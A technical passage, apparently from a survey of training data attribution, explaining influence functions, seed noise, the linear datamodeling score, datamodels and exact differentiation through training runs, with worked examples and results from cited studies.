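| Reflexives ("himself") | 75.0% | 49.9% | 30% |
| Facts, public-domain and openly licensed text | 18.8% | 15.1% | 35% |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 20.5% | 17.3% | 26% |

Guessing would score 50% on the grammatical questions and almost 0% on the facts. Removing the sentences therefore eliminated most of what the model had learned about three of the grammatical rules, but had much less effect on quantifiers and facts. Only 52 facts in the first collection and 261 in Wikipedia met the condition that the full model got them right and the other model didn't.

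Influence scores found relevant data and were higher on average for sentences with the property than for the rest. They were not always better than a simple keyword search, which found the right sentences every time for reflexives and did equally well for questions, but did worse on the other properties. With the most consistent of the three approximations, 66% of the top sentences for Wikipedia facts mentioned only one of the two names, and 19% mentioned both.

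A sentence without the property may still have helped the model. "The boy hurt his knee" contains no reflexive, but it could support "The boy hurt himself" because it links "boy" with "his". The share in the top ten therefore measures how well the scores match the researchers' definition of relevant data, and a low share doesn't prove that the scores measure influence incorrectly.

A high share depends only on the ranking of the scores, so it doesn't show that they predict the size of a deletion effect. Scaling the gradients to unit length discards the size and favors very short sentences. Among the top sentences for facts, 22% were fragments without a main verb, such as a place and a date.

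Each score estimates the effect of one sentence, but the models were retrained without a whole group of sentences. Testing the size of the predictions would mean adding up the unscaled estimates for all the removed sentences and comparing the total with the measured difference in log-probability between the two models. It would also take several training runs of each model. Sindlinger and colleagues trained each one only once, with the data in a different order, so some of the difference between them comes from random variation.

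## Training randomness and how large a deletion must be to measure

Training a neural network twice on the same data with the same program usually produces different networks, because the initial parameters and the order of the examples are random. A number called the seed determines both. With a large dataset, changing the seed usually changes a network's output more than deleting one example does. The change measured from a single retraining run is then mostly noise, so even a perfect prediction of the removal effect can appear wrong. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) reports that agreement between predictions and retraining drops sharply when the deletion shrinks to a single example.

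Averaging over seeds reduces the noise. The expected leave-one-out effect is the average output of networks trained without an example minus the average output of those trained with it. According to *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, halving the error in this estimate takes four times as many training runs. *LoRIF* (2026) used 2,550 runs to measure 50 single deletions from a dataset of only 1,024 text sequences. The runs covered 50 seeds, and runs with the same seed shared initial parameters and data order, which removes some of the noise.

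### Signal, noise and curvature

Larger deletions are easier to measure, but they require extrapolating the linear estimate further from the point where its slope was calculated. Suppose that deleting k similar examples changes a network's output by 0.001k + 0.000001k². The influence estimate is the linear part, 0.001k. Suppose the output has a standard deviation of 0.1 across seeds. If we train R networks with the k examples and R without them, the difference between the two average outputs has a standard error of 0.1·√(2/R). The last two columns give the R at which this error is a tenth of the quantity we want to measure.

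| Examples deleted | True effect | Influence estimate | Shortfall | R to measure the effect | R to measure the shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001001 | 0.001 | 0.1% | 2 million | 2 trillion |
| 10 | 0.0101 | 0.01 | 1% | 19,600 | 200 million |
| 100 | 0.11 | 0.1 | 9% | 166 | 20,000 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 1 | 50% | 1 | 2 |

The estimate is most accurate for deletions too small to measure in any practical experiment. When a deletion is large enough to measure with a single run, the estimate is only half the true effect. With 100 deletions and 166 runs, the standard error is about as large as the gap between the estimate and the true effect, so the experiment would show that an effect exists but not whether the estimate is too small. For random groups, the members' effects partly cancel, so the signal grows more slowly, roughly with the square root of the group size.

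### The linear datamodeling score

Most tests of attribution methods on neural networks now remove large random groups. They report the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which *TRAK* (2023) introduced. Calculating it takes five steps:

1. Draw M random subsets of the training set, all of the same size.
2. Train R networks on each subset with different seeds, and average their outputs on one test example.
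3. Predict the output for each subset by adding up the attribution scores of the examples in it.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between the M predictions and the M average outputs.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for other test examples, using the same networks, and average the correlations.

For an influence function, an example's attribution score is its influence estimate with the sign reversed. Summing the influence estimates of the removed examples gives the same ranking as summing the attribution scores of the remaining ones, because the scores of all the training examples have a fixed total. *Bergson* (2026), an open-source attribution library, used 400 retraining runs to compare four methods on 50 test items.

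If a random subset keeps a fraction α of n examples, the variance of its summed scores is nα(1 − α) times the variance of the individual scores. This is largest at α = ½. For CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, the standard deviation of sums over random halves is 112 times that of the individual scores, which helps explain why many evaluations remove half the data.

Noise still matters at that size. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, define λ as the variance between seeds divided by the variance of the average output between subsets. With R seeds per subset, noise multiplies the ordinary (Pearson) correlation by

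1 / √(1 + λ/R)

With half the data removed, the median λ was 3.43 for an image classifier on CIFAR-10, 0.39 for the language model GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, and 0.19 for BERT on a question-answering task.

The formula gives the highest correlation that a perfect prediction could achieve. The table below applies it to CIFAR-10. Only the λ for half the data was measured. The others are estimates based on the assumption that the effects of deletions add up and the seed noise stays the same.

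| Share removed | λ | Highest correlation, one seed | Highest correlation, five seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| half | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| 10% | 9.5 | 0.31 | 0.59 |
| 1% | 87 | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| one image | 43,000 | 0.005 | 0.01 |

Under these assumptions, a perfect method tested on randomly chosen single deletions would have a correlation of about 0.01 after five retraining runs per deletion. Reaching 0.9 would take about 180,000 runs per deletion. Tests that delete the examples with the highest estimated influence have a stronger signal, so a perfect method could reach a higher correlation on them.

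Published tests differ in how much data they remove. Rubinstein and Hopkins removed between 0.1% and 5% in their logistic regression experiments, while Vary and colleagues removed half. Correlations from deletions of such different sizes aren't comparable. A correlation of 0.2 would be close to the highest achievable for 1% deletions with five seeds, but poor for deletions of half the data. Removing more data also makes the linear prediction less accurate and changes the slope that best predicts the outcomes, as the next subsection shows.

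The numbers of seeds and subsets affect the score too. Vary and colleagues estimated the noise from the variation between networks trained on the same subset, then subtracted its contribution. Using two seeds per subset, they reproduced the usual five-seed score with two to five times fewer runs. They also corrected a bias that pulls the rank correlation towards zero when there are few subsets. On CIFAR-10, 32 subsets with this correction gave as accurate an estimate as 96 without it.

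LDS is a rank correlation, so it can be high even when the predicted changes are the wrong size. When random halves of a large dataset are removed, the influence estimates are only about half as large as the Newton steps, but this doesn't lower the score because the factor is about the same for every half.

Unequal errors in the attribution scores lower the LDS. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) points out that a single very inaccurate score can ruin the sums used as predictions. These sums also leave out interactions between examples. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) notes that two different functions of the training set can have the same individual scores, and the LDS of those scores cannot distinguish the functions.

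### Datamodels and average slopes

A datamodel predicts a network's output from a list of the training examples it saw. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, trained networks on random subsets and fitted a linear formula to their outputs on one test image:

predicted output = β₀ + the sum of βᵢ over the examples i in the subset

The output was the margin, the network's raw score for the correct class minus its highest raw score for any other class. For CIFAR-10, they trained 300,000 networks on random halves of the data, each taking 17 seconds. They also fitted datamodels to subsets containing 10%, 20% and 75% of the data.

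An influence function gives the slope at the full dataset, while a datamodel gives an average slope over many datasets with examples missing. The difference can be large even without seed noise. The five-point regression from earlier has three points at (1, 1) and two at (2, 0). Suppose each point is present with probability p, and the fitted slope is set to zero if no points are present. The table shows each method's prediction of how much deleting one point at x = 2 will raise the fitted slope.

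| Method | Predicted change |
|---|---|
| Influence estimate at the full dataset | 0.099 |
| Exact deletion from the full dataset | 0.156 |
| Datamodel, p = 0.9 | 0.194 |
| Datamodel, p = 0.5 | 0.362 |

At p = 0.5, half of the subsets lack the other point at x = 2. In those subsets, deleting the remaining one usually moves the slope by 0.57 or more, which raises the average. The p = 0.5 datamodel overestimates the effect of deleting one point from the full dataset by more than a factor of two. For deleting both points, it predicts a change of 0.724, close to the true change of 0.727. The match is partly luck, but an average slope can include the effect of losing a whole group, which the slope at the full dataset does not include.

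Ilyas and colleagues describe the same trade-off for images. If the training set contains many photographs of planes against a blue sky, removing a few hardly affects the classification of another such photograph, so a datamodel fitted to nearly complete datasets would give each one almost no weight. Smaller subsets sometimes lack most of the group, so fitting a datamodel to them can capture the group's effect and divide it among the members. But if an unusual test image depends on only two or three training images, small subsets will nearly always lack some of them, so larger subsets are better for identifying them.

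The datamodels' predictions for new random halves of CIFAR-10 had a correlation above 0.99 with the average output of 100 networks trained on each half. This correlation pools different test images, so it is partly due to some images being easier to classify than others. Ilyas and colleagues also plotted three test images separately and found a clear linear relationship for each.

The datamodels also worked for deletions unlike the ones used to fit them. The researchers removed 10 to 1,280 training images, at most 2.6% of the data, chosen for their apparent relevance to a test image. The rank correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.98, again pooled over test images. They then searched for small sets whose removal would make networks misclassify a test image. For a fifth of the test images, they found sets of fewer than 40 training images using datamodels, whereas the best alternative,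 from a group that included influence functions, required removing more than 600. Datamodels are therefore much more useful for choosing these deletions, but fitting them takes hundreds of thousands of training runs.

### When the two slopes agree

Saunshi and colleagues prove that each coefficient in a datamodel equals the average effect of including the corresponding training example, over random choices of the others. This holds for any p and any kind of model, if the fit has no penalty. In their analysis, a network's output is a constant, plus a term for each training example, a term for each pair, and so on, with all the terms uncorrelated over random subsets. A linear fit captures the constant and the single-example terms, and the remaining terms become error. The penalty that Ilyas and colleagues used moves every coefficient towards zero and sets the smallest ones to zero.

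A datamodel's coefficient agrees with the influence estimate, apart from its sign, under two conditions. First, deleting the example must have about the same effect whichever other examples are present, so that the average effect matches the effect at the full dataset. Second, the derivative must accurately predict the effect of deleting it from the full dataset, which requires low leverage and nearly constant curvature. The harmonic analysis covers only whole deletions, so it can't show that the derivative is accurate. In the five-point regression, leverage accounts for the gap between 0.099 and 0.156, and averaging over subsets accounts for the gap between 0.156 and 0.362.

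Raising p towards 1 brings the average effect closer to the effect at the full dataset. But the subsets then differ by fewer examples, and seed noise hides the effect of those differences.

Saunshi and colleagues also estimate the error of the best possible linear datamodel without fitting one. They train networks on pairs of overlapping random subsets and measure how similar the outputs are. If the outputs stay similar as the overlap shrinks, the interactions between examples must be small. The number of networks needed to estimate this error to a given accuracy doesn't depend on the size of the training set, whereas fitting a datamodel can require more networks as the dataset grows.

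For nearly half of 1,000 test images, interactions accounted for less than 10% of the mean squared margin. That total includes the constant part of the margin, so an image that networks always classify confidently can have a low percentage even if interactions cause most of the variation between subsets. This may also partly explain why the linear fit looked worst for images near the boundary between classes, where the average margin is close to zero.

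### Predicting a shift in the distribution

*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) instead makes the randomness part of the prediction. It treats each training run as a random draw from a distribution of possible networks, which shifts when data is deleted. To predict the shift, one trains several networks, changes each one's parameters by its own influence estimate, and collects their outputs. These outputs should have the same distribution as those of networks retrained without the data, but the individual networks don't have to match.

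The shift can take several forms. In a regression with one input, deleting one point changed the average prediction most. Deleting a neighboring point changed the average only a little but made the predictions vary much more between training runs. The Wasserstein distance reflects both changes because it measures how far the outputs in one distribution would have to move to match the other.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove two results that connect this idea to influence functions without assuming a convex loss. The first concerns how a network's parameters respond, over training with gradually shrinking steps, to a tiny change in one example's weight. If training converges quickly enough to a local minimum, and the example's gradient has no component in directions where the loss is flat, this response converges to the influence estimate plus an unpredictable part in those flat directions.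 For a small network predicting the strength of concrete, the correlation between the response and the influence estimate reached about 90% late in training, and the unpredictable part hardly affected the network's outputs.

The second result assumes that the probability of training ending at particular parameters falls exponentially with their loss. In the limit where nearly all the probability lies at the lowest loss, and for small enough changes in weight, moving every network by its influence estimate matches the distribution for the reweighted dataset as well as any smooth shift of the parameters can.

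Neither result guarantees accuracy for a full deletion. In the earlier two-parameter model with inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), training from zero eventually brings θ₂ to 1 if the second example has any positive weight, but leaves θ₂ at 0 if it has none. The influence estimate of zero change is therefore correct for any partial reduction in weight but wrong for deletion.

### What enough seeds can reveal

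To test single deletions, Mlodozeniec and colleagues retrained the concrete network many times for each deleted example. In individual runs, the correlation between predicted and actual outputs was near zero. When they averaged both over hundreds of seeds, the correlation approached 90%, even though the original and retrained networks used independent seeds. One deletion can therefore have a predictable average effect, but the experiment doesn't directly test influence functions because the predictions came from differentiating through training.

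Some of the near-zero correlations in earlier tests of single deletions may therefore reflect noise rather than bad predictions. Averaging over seeds would not remove the systematic gaps that Bae and colleagues measured, such as the effect of continuing to train after the deletion.

Summarizing the distribution differently also changes which data look important. Mlodozeniec and colleagues ranked random subsets by how much training on them changed the output distribution. The table shows how much the top tenth of subsets by change in average output overlapped with the top tenth by each of the other two measures. The overlap expected by chance is about 10%.

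| Task | Wasserstein distance | Change in variance |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of concrete | 47% | 8% |
| Handwritten digits | 54% | 11% |

So the subsets that change the average most are no more likely than others to change the variance most. Only differentiating through training predicted changes in variance well; the influence function methods did not.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues recommend calculating the LDS with Wasserstein distances as well as averages, which needs no extra training runs. Unlike the ordinary LDS, this version is sensitive to the size of the predicted changes. Common approximations to the Hessian often rank changes well but get their size wrong by a large factor. They corrected the size by multiplying the approximate inverse Hessian by a constant, chosen so that multiplying a training gradient by the true Hessian and then by the approximate inverse gives back roughly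 the same gradient. The correction left the ordinary LDS unchanged and slightly improved the Wasserstein version.

In a later version of the paper, Mlodozeniec and colleagues used influence estimates to choose 5,000 harmful images to remove from CIFAR-10 before retraining an image classifier. Test accuracy improved when they chose the images separately for each seed, and it improved more on average when they chose them by their average estimate over ten seeds. This supports combining estimates from several networks. The extra gain may come from less noisy estimates, since the experiment did not compare the average with equally precise estimates for a single seed.

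## Differentiating through the training run

An influence function describes how a minimum of the training loss moves when an example's weight changes slightly. Unrolled differentiation tracks the effect of that change through every optimizer update. It gives the derivative of the model that training produced, whether or not training reached a minimum. This derivative depends on the initialization, the learning rate and the order of the data. Predicting the effect of deleting the example still requires extrapolating linearly from the derivative to a weight of zero.

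### Two steps of gradient descent

At each step, gradient descent subtracts the gradient times a learning rate η from the parameters. Give one example the weight 1 − t, and let δₖ be the derivative of the parameters with respect to t after k steps. Differentiating a single update at t = 0 gives

δₖ₊₁ = (I − ηHₖ)·δₖ + η·gₖ

where Hₖ is the Hessian and gₖ the example's gradient at step k. The last term is the push that the example no longer supplies at this step. The other term carries forward the shift from earlier steps, which each update shrinks in directions where the loss curves upwards (as long as the learning rate is not too large).

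Take the earlier values 2, 4, 4 and 10, with loss ½(θ − x)² for each, and start from θ = 0 with η = 0.1. Training on all four values moves θ to 2 and then to 3.2. Without the 10, θ moves to 1 and then to 1.7, so the removal effect after two steps is −1.5. The derivative is

δ₁ = 0.1 × (0 − 10) = −1

δ₂ = (1 − 0.1 × 4) × (−1) + 0.1 × (2 − 10) = −1.4

At the second step, the derivative uses the gradient of the 10 at θ = 2, which is −8. In the run without the 10, θ is only 1 at that step, and the gradient would be −9. The difference, multiplied by the learning rate, is the missing −0.1.

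| Steps | Prediction from the derivative | True change | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.00 | −1.00 | 0% |
| 2 | −1.40 | −1.50 | 7% |
| 5 | −1.48 | −1.84 | 20% |
| 10 | −1.29 | −1.73 | 25% |
| no limit | −1.25 | −1.67 | 25% |

The prediction is exact after one step because a single update is linear in the example weights. With unlimited training, the derivative becomes the ordinary influence estimate, and the shortfall becomes ¼, the example's leverage.

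Even an exact derivative can miss nearly all of the effect of deleting an example. In the earlier two-parameter model with inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), training from zero without the second example leaves θ₂ at 0. With the example and η = 0.1, θ₂ reaches 0.41 after five steps, and the derivative predicts that deletion would lower it by 0.33. After 50 steps θ₂ is 0.99, so deletion would lower it by 0.99, but the derivative predicts a drop of only 0.03. The derivative is small because, after that many steps, slightly reducing the example's weight barely changes θ₂. Even half the weight would have brought θ₂ to 0.92.

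### Treating training as a few segments

The recurrence needs the parameters at every training step, which is a lot to store for a large model. According to *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, by 2024 no one had applied exact unrolling to a model with more than about 300,000 parameters. The paper introduced SOURCE, an approximation that needs only a few saved checkpoints.

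SOURCE divides the run into segments and assumes that the average Hessian and the average gradient stay constant within each one. The recurrence then has a simple sum. Over K steps, in a direction where the average loss has curvature s, it multiplies the example's gradient by

(1 − e^(−ηKs)) / s

apart from a factor of 1/n. In a strongly curved direction this is close to 1/s, as in an influence function. In a flat direction it is close to ηK, which reflects how far K steps can move the parameters. An influence function with damping of 1/(ηK) behaves in nearly the same way. For example, with 100 steps, η = 0.1 and s = 0.01, the undamped factor is 100, the SOURCE factor is 9.5, and the damped one is 9.1. Damping can therefore stand in for the limited length of a training run, and the formula gives a value for a constant that people usually tune by hand.

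Each later segment multiplies the shift by e^(−ηKs). Later training therefore removes most of an early example's effect in strongly curved directions but little of it in flat ones.

In the tests, SOURCE used six checkpoints and three segments. The researchers removed random halves of the data and measured the linear datamodeling score, the rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs. With checkpoints from a single training run, SOURCE scored higher than influence functions, TRAK and TracIn on every task. It also did well in two settings where influence functions are least suitable. In one, the networks had trained for only three epochs on partly corrupted data. In the other, they had trained on one dataset and then on a second, and the researchers removed data from the first stage, which an influence function cannot treat separately.

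SOURCE still approximates the Hessian and averages over possible batch orders. A wrong prediction could come from an inaccurate estimate of the derivative, from extrapolating too far with it, or from differences between training runs.

### An exact derivative for one particular model

A metagradient is the derivative of a trained model's output with respect to a choice made before training. If that choice is how to weight the training examples, the metagradient contains the unrolled derivative for every example. Automatic differentiation computes it by working backwards from the final measurement, which requires every intermediate state of the run in reverse order. Storing everything a direct calculation needs would take terabytes even for a small digit classifier.

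In *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) solve the storage problem with REPLAY, an algorithm that saves a few states and reruns parts of training to recover the others. REPLAY splits the run into k segments, each of those into k more, and so on. For T steps, it stores about k·log_k(T) states and takes as much computation as 1 + log_k(T) training runs. With 1,024 steps, that means about 20 stored states and the computation of 11 runs for k = 2, or 64 states and the computation of three runs for k = 32. Training has to be deterministic, so that rerunning it from a saved state reproduces the original states.

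*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) used REPLAY to predict the effects of deleting training examples. It also introduced single-model attribution, which means predicting how one specific model would have differed if its training data had been different. Every retraining run uses the original initialization, data order and other random choices, and the deleted examples have weight zero in their batches. This removes the seed noise and mismatched comparisons that complicated earlier tests. Because the derivative is exact up to rounding, the only other error comes from extrapolating linearly to weight zero.

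The researchers deleted random sets of 1% of the training data. For a ResNet-9 image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, the rank correlation between predicted and actual test losses was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for the best earlier method. For the language model Gemma-2B, fine-tuned on instructions, the correlation was 0.97, while earlier methods did no better than chance. The predicted losses were also nearly the right size. Predictions from TRAK and from an influence function with an approximate Hessian were so far off in scale that the researchers had to rescale them to fit on the same plot.

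The comparison is somewhat unfair to the earlier methods, which predict an average over training runs and so can't capture effects specific to one seed. The 0.96 is still strong evidence that a linear approximation can predict the effect of removing 500 random images from 50,000, even for a network with a non-convex loss. So non-convexity alone can't explain the poor results of earlier methods on neural networks.

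Averaging single-model predictions over many seeds would give the expected effect of a deletion on a newly trained model, but that average does not determine the effect on any one model.

### Larger deletions

MAGIC's scores fell as the share of training examples deleted rose from 1% to 20%. The derivative was the same for every deletion and the comparison stayed fair, so the decline comes from the curvature of the weight path.

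Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, give exact figures for two other models. They retrained each model on 300 random subsets per deletion size and repeated the experiment with several seeds.

| Model | Training examples | 1% deleted | 5% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| GPT-2-type model, fine-tuned on short stories | 2,048 | 0.995 | 0.996 |

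The image classifier was trained from scratch, while the language model started from a pretrained checkpoint. Fine-tuning may have kept the language model in a region where its response to the weights is nearly linear, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to be sure. There is therefore no universal percentage at which the linear approximation fails.

All of these sets were random. Near-duplicates would be a harder test, because the predictions are additive even when the derivative is exact.

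### Training that responds smoothly

An exact derivative can still be useless for predicting the effect of deleting a training example. Suppose a model's output changes by t + 0.01·sin(1000t) when we remove a fraction t of an example's weight. The slope at t = 0 is 11, but full deletion changes the output by only about 1.01. The sine term contributes 10 of the slope's 11, yet it never changes the output by more than 0.01.

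Engstrom and colleagues found that ordinary training procedures often produce metagradients that are infinite or unhelpful. They therefore measure how smoothly a training procedure responds to a change in its settings, a property they call metasmoothness. The test trains the model three times, with the settings shifted by 0, h and 2h in some direction v, and calculates

|f(z + 2hv) − 2f(z + hv) + f(z)| / h²

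where f is the measurement and z the original settings. If the second shift changes the output by about as much as the first, the result is small. The test needs no metagradients, so numerical errors in computing them cannot affect it.

A training recipe may need altering if it uses the optimizer Adam, which divides each parameter's update by √v, where v is a running average of that parameter's squared gradients. The slope of √v is 1/(2√v), which is infinite at v = 0. Ilyas and Engstrom added a small constant under the root, which limits the slope to 5,000 for GPT-2 (with a constant of 10⁻⁸) and 500 for Gemma-2B (with 10⁻⁶). Their image classifier used log-sum-exp pooling, a smooth alternative to taking the maximum.

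They also found a simpler remedy, which is to train normally for a few hundred steps and treat the result as the initialization. The derivative then covers only the later steps, so it can't predict the effect of removing an example from the whole run.

The high scores therefore apply to recipes that researchers chose or altered to respond smoothly. If a model's training was not smooth, retraining with a smoother recipe gives accurate predictions about the new model rather than the original.

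### Where the exact derivative stops predicting

Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, tested MAGIC on language models with 86 million or 152 million parameters that were learning arithmetic from scratch. Half of the training text came from the web, and half was synthetic arithmetic presented as worked examples, isolated facts, descriptions in words, and code. The training data included problems in which multiplication comes before addition, but in the 200 test problems addition comes first. The larger model eventually solved all 200.

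Differentiating through the smaller model's full run of 30,518 steps failed numerically. The derivative grew by 0.4–0.5% with each step backwards, which compounds to a factor of more than 10⁵⁰, while 32-bit floating-point numbers only go up to about 10³⁸. As a result, 44.7% of the scores were not finite. Limiting the size of the derivative during the backward pass made every score finite, but the scores' correlations with retraining were only 0.17 and 0.22.

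Each of those correlations was computed from only 12 retrained subsets, which is too few to distinguish them from zero but enough to rule out agreement close to 1. The limited derivative is also no longer exact, so this failure does not show how well an exact derivative would have predicted the retraining results.

Short training windows allow a cleaner test. Lee and colleagues started from a saved checkpoint, trained for a few more steps, and differentiated through only those steps. For each window, they removed random sets of 1% of its text blocks and retrained from the same checkpoint.

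| Model | Steps | Blocks per step | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 86M | 25 | 512 | 0.90 to 0.99 |
| 86M | 100 | 256 | 0.57 to 0.94 |
| 86M | 200 | 256 | 0.28 |
| 86M | 400 | 256 | −0.08 |
| 152M | 100 | 512 | 0.86 to 0.99 |
| 86M, full run, limited derivative | 30,518 | 64 | 0.17 and 0.22 |

The deleted share was the same in every window, so the collapse at 400 steps is different from the decline MAGIC showed for larger deletions. A small change early in a window has more updates in which to grow, and the linear prediction gets worse as the change grows. Batch size may matter too. Reducing it to 64 blocks lowered the correlation to 0.08, but smaller batches also meant more steps for the same amount of text, so the experiment can't separate the effect of batch size from that of step count.

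For the larger model, the researchers placed four windows at different stages of learning. The median correlation over eight test problems was 0.99 in three of them and 0.86 in the other, where the model had just begun to solve problems. A simpler score, the product of the block's gradient and the test gradient at the starting checkpoint, reached only 0.21 and 0.13 in the two windows where they tried it. Following the updates therefore raises the correlation substantially, even over 100 steps.

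The effects in these windows were tiny. In the first window, removing 1% of the blocks typically changed the test loss by 0.0003, from a starting value of 0.34. The number of solved problems also changed by only a few in the windows where the researchers checked it. A high correlation in these windows means that the scores predict small changes in loss, but it doesn't show whether they could predict when a model acquires a skill.

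### Scores for one run, and deletion of a whole family

Each ranking of individual blocks predicted the results of retraining well in its own run but did not carry over to other runs. Lee and colleagues compared windows that used identical blocks but differed in batch size, optimizer or damping, and the rank correlations between their scores were between −0.01 and 0.09. Changing the seed gave similar results. The same block could be among the most helpful in one run and unimportant in the next.

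Averaging over runs could recover whatever the rankings have in common, but only with many runs. If each score is a shared value plus independent variation, and scores from two runs have a correlation of 0.05, it would take about 80 runs for the average score to have a correlation of 0.9 with the shared value.

Patterns among the four arithmetic formats were more stable. In the early windows, worked examples and isolated facts were two to three times as common among the most helpful 5% of blocks as in the text overall, and about equally common among the most harmful 5%. Each format's average score was close to zero and changed sign between windows.

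Lee and colleagues also deleted each format entirely. They started from the checkpoint where the larger model solved 17 of the 200 problems, removed 3,200 of 25,600 blocks, and trained on the rest for eight epochs. The table shows averages over three seeds.

| Blocks removed | Problems solved, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Random | 148 |
| Descriptions in words | 144 |
| Code | 139 |
| Isolated facts | 126 |
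| Worked examples | 0 |

The individual scores average out near zero, so they don't indicate that removing all the worked examples would leave the model unable to solve any problem. But the deletion experiment ran for longer and counted correct answers instead of measuring loss, so it isn't a direct test of the summed scores. The test problems were also in the same format as the worked examples, so the model may have lost the ability to answer in that format rather than the ability to calculate.

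The more common a format was among the helpful blocks, the more harm deleting it did. With four formats, the two rankings would match exactly by chance one time in 24.

### The wrong optimizer and the accumulated error

Many earlier methods differentiate through plain stochastic gradient descent even when the model was trained with AdamW. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) treats this mismatch as a source of error separate from linear extrapolation and from numerical effects such as rounding. In plain gradient descent, an example's gradient enters the update linearly. AdamW also uses running averages of past gradients and their squares, so removing one gradient also changes the size of later updates.

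Deng and colleagues derived a formula that follows all of these quantities. To test it, they removed one example from a single update, left the rest of the run unchanged, and compared the predicted and actual changes in loss.

| Model and data | Learning rate | Gradient-descent formula | AdamW formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, digits | 10⁻³ | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Small network, digits | 10⁻⁵ | 0.72 | 0.79 |
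| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 10⁻⁴ | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 10⁻⁵ | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Using the right optimizer helped in every case, but the rank correlations were still low at high learning rates. Most of the remaining error came from estimating how the parameters move, and this error grew with the learning rate and the number of steps left after the removal. For examples removed close to the end of training, the AdamW formula ranked the members of a batch almost perfectly at every learning rate. This is the pattern in the two-step example, where the prediction was exact after one step and got worse with each of the next few.

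A low learning rate has a drawback, because the model trains less unless it takes extra steps. Deng and colleagues did not test MAGIC, so their figures are weak evidence of how an exact derivative would perform with a smooth recipe.

They also derived a formula that estimates the size of each example's error without retraining. In two small networks trained on digits, its estimates had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the true errors. The formula could help users identify which predictions to distrust, but results from two small networks are limited evidence that it would work elsewhere.

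The same trade-off affects data selection, where predicting further ahead captures more of an example's effect but accumulates more error. Deng and colleagues chose training examples by their predicted effect K steps ahead. For a small network, the best K was 5 at a learning rate of 10⁻², 10 at 10⁻³, and 25 at 10⁻⁴.

### Many test examples at once

MAGIC needs a separate backward pass through the training run for every test example. On CIFAR-10, one pass takes three to five times as long as training the model, or about 15 minutes on one GPU. For a single test image, TRAK and the approximate influence function were 20 to 100 times slower than MAGIC, but their running time hardly increases with more test images, while MAGIC's increases in proportion.

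Chen and colleagues reduce the number of passes by combining test examples. Differentiation is linear, so a backward pass that starts from a weighted sum of test gradients returns the same weighted sum of the test examples' scores. After each backward pass, a forward pass through training measures how closely each test example's scores match the combined scores. The method then approximates every test example's scores from the combined scores obtained so far.

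They propose two ways to choose the combinations. MAGE is designed to minimize the total squared error in the scores, which depends mostly on the test examples with the largest scores. SPELL weights test examples roughly equally, which suits the linear datamodeling score. The table gives this score for 500 test examples after random 1% deletions.

| Method | Backward passes | ResNet-9 | GPT-2-type model |
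|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 500 | 0.91 | 0.995 |
| SPELL | 100 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| MAGE | 100 | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| SPELL | 50 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| MAGE | 50 | 0.24 | 0.30 |

SPELL did better than the other practical methods with the same number of passes, but using a fifth of the passes cut the correlation by about half. Someone who cares about only 50 of the test examples would do better to run MAGIC on those.

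### Beyond the straight line

Gunn (2026) argues in *How to sketch a learning algorithm* that no amount of extra computation reduces the error of additive predictions. Gunn also points out that tests on random deletions may miss important uses, such as removing many closely related examples.

The alternative is to add higher-order terms. In the two-step example, the exact path is 3.2 − 1.4t − 0.1t², so a second-order prediction gives the true change of −1.5. The two-parameter model needs more terms. After 50 steps, the first-order prediction is a drop of 0.03, but the true drop is 0.99. The next four terms are each larger than the one before, and ten terms together give a drop of 0.985.

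With n examples, the second-order terms alone involve about n² pairs, too many to store for a large dataset. Gunn's method instead picks random directions in the space of example weights and computes several orders of derivatives along each one during training. Combining the results from many directions gives an estimate of the effect of deleting any small set of examples, including the interactions among them. For an error of ε, the computation grows like 1/ε². Ignoring constants and logarithms, an error of 0.1 would take as much computation as 100 training runs, and an error of 0.01 would take 10,000.

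The guarantee requires the higher-order terms to shrink fast enough, a condition Gunn calls stability. The terms must shrink faster if more deletions are allowed. Gunn found that the condition held in a few experiments with microgpt, a very small language model.
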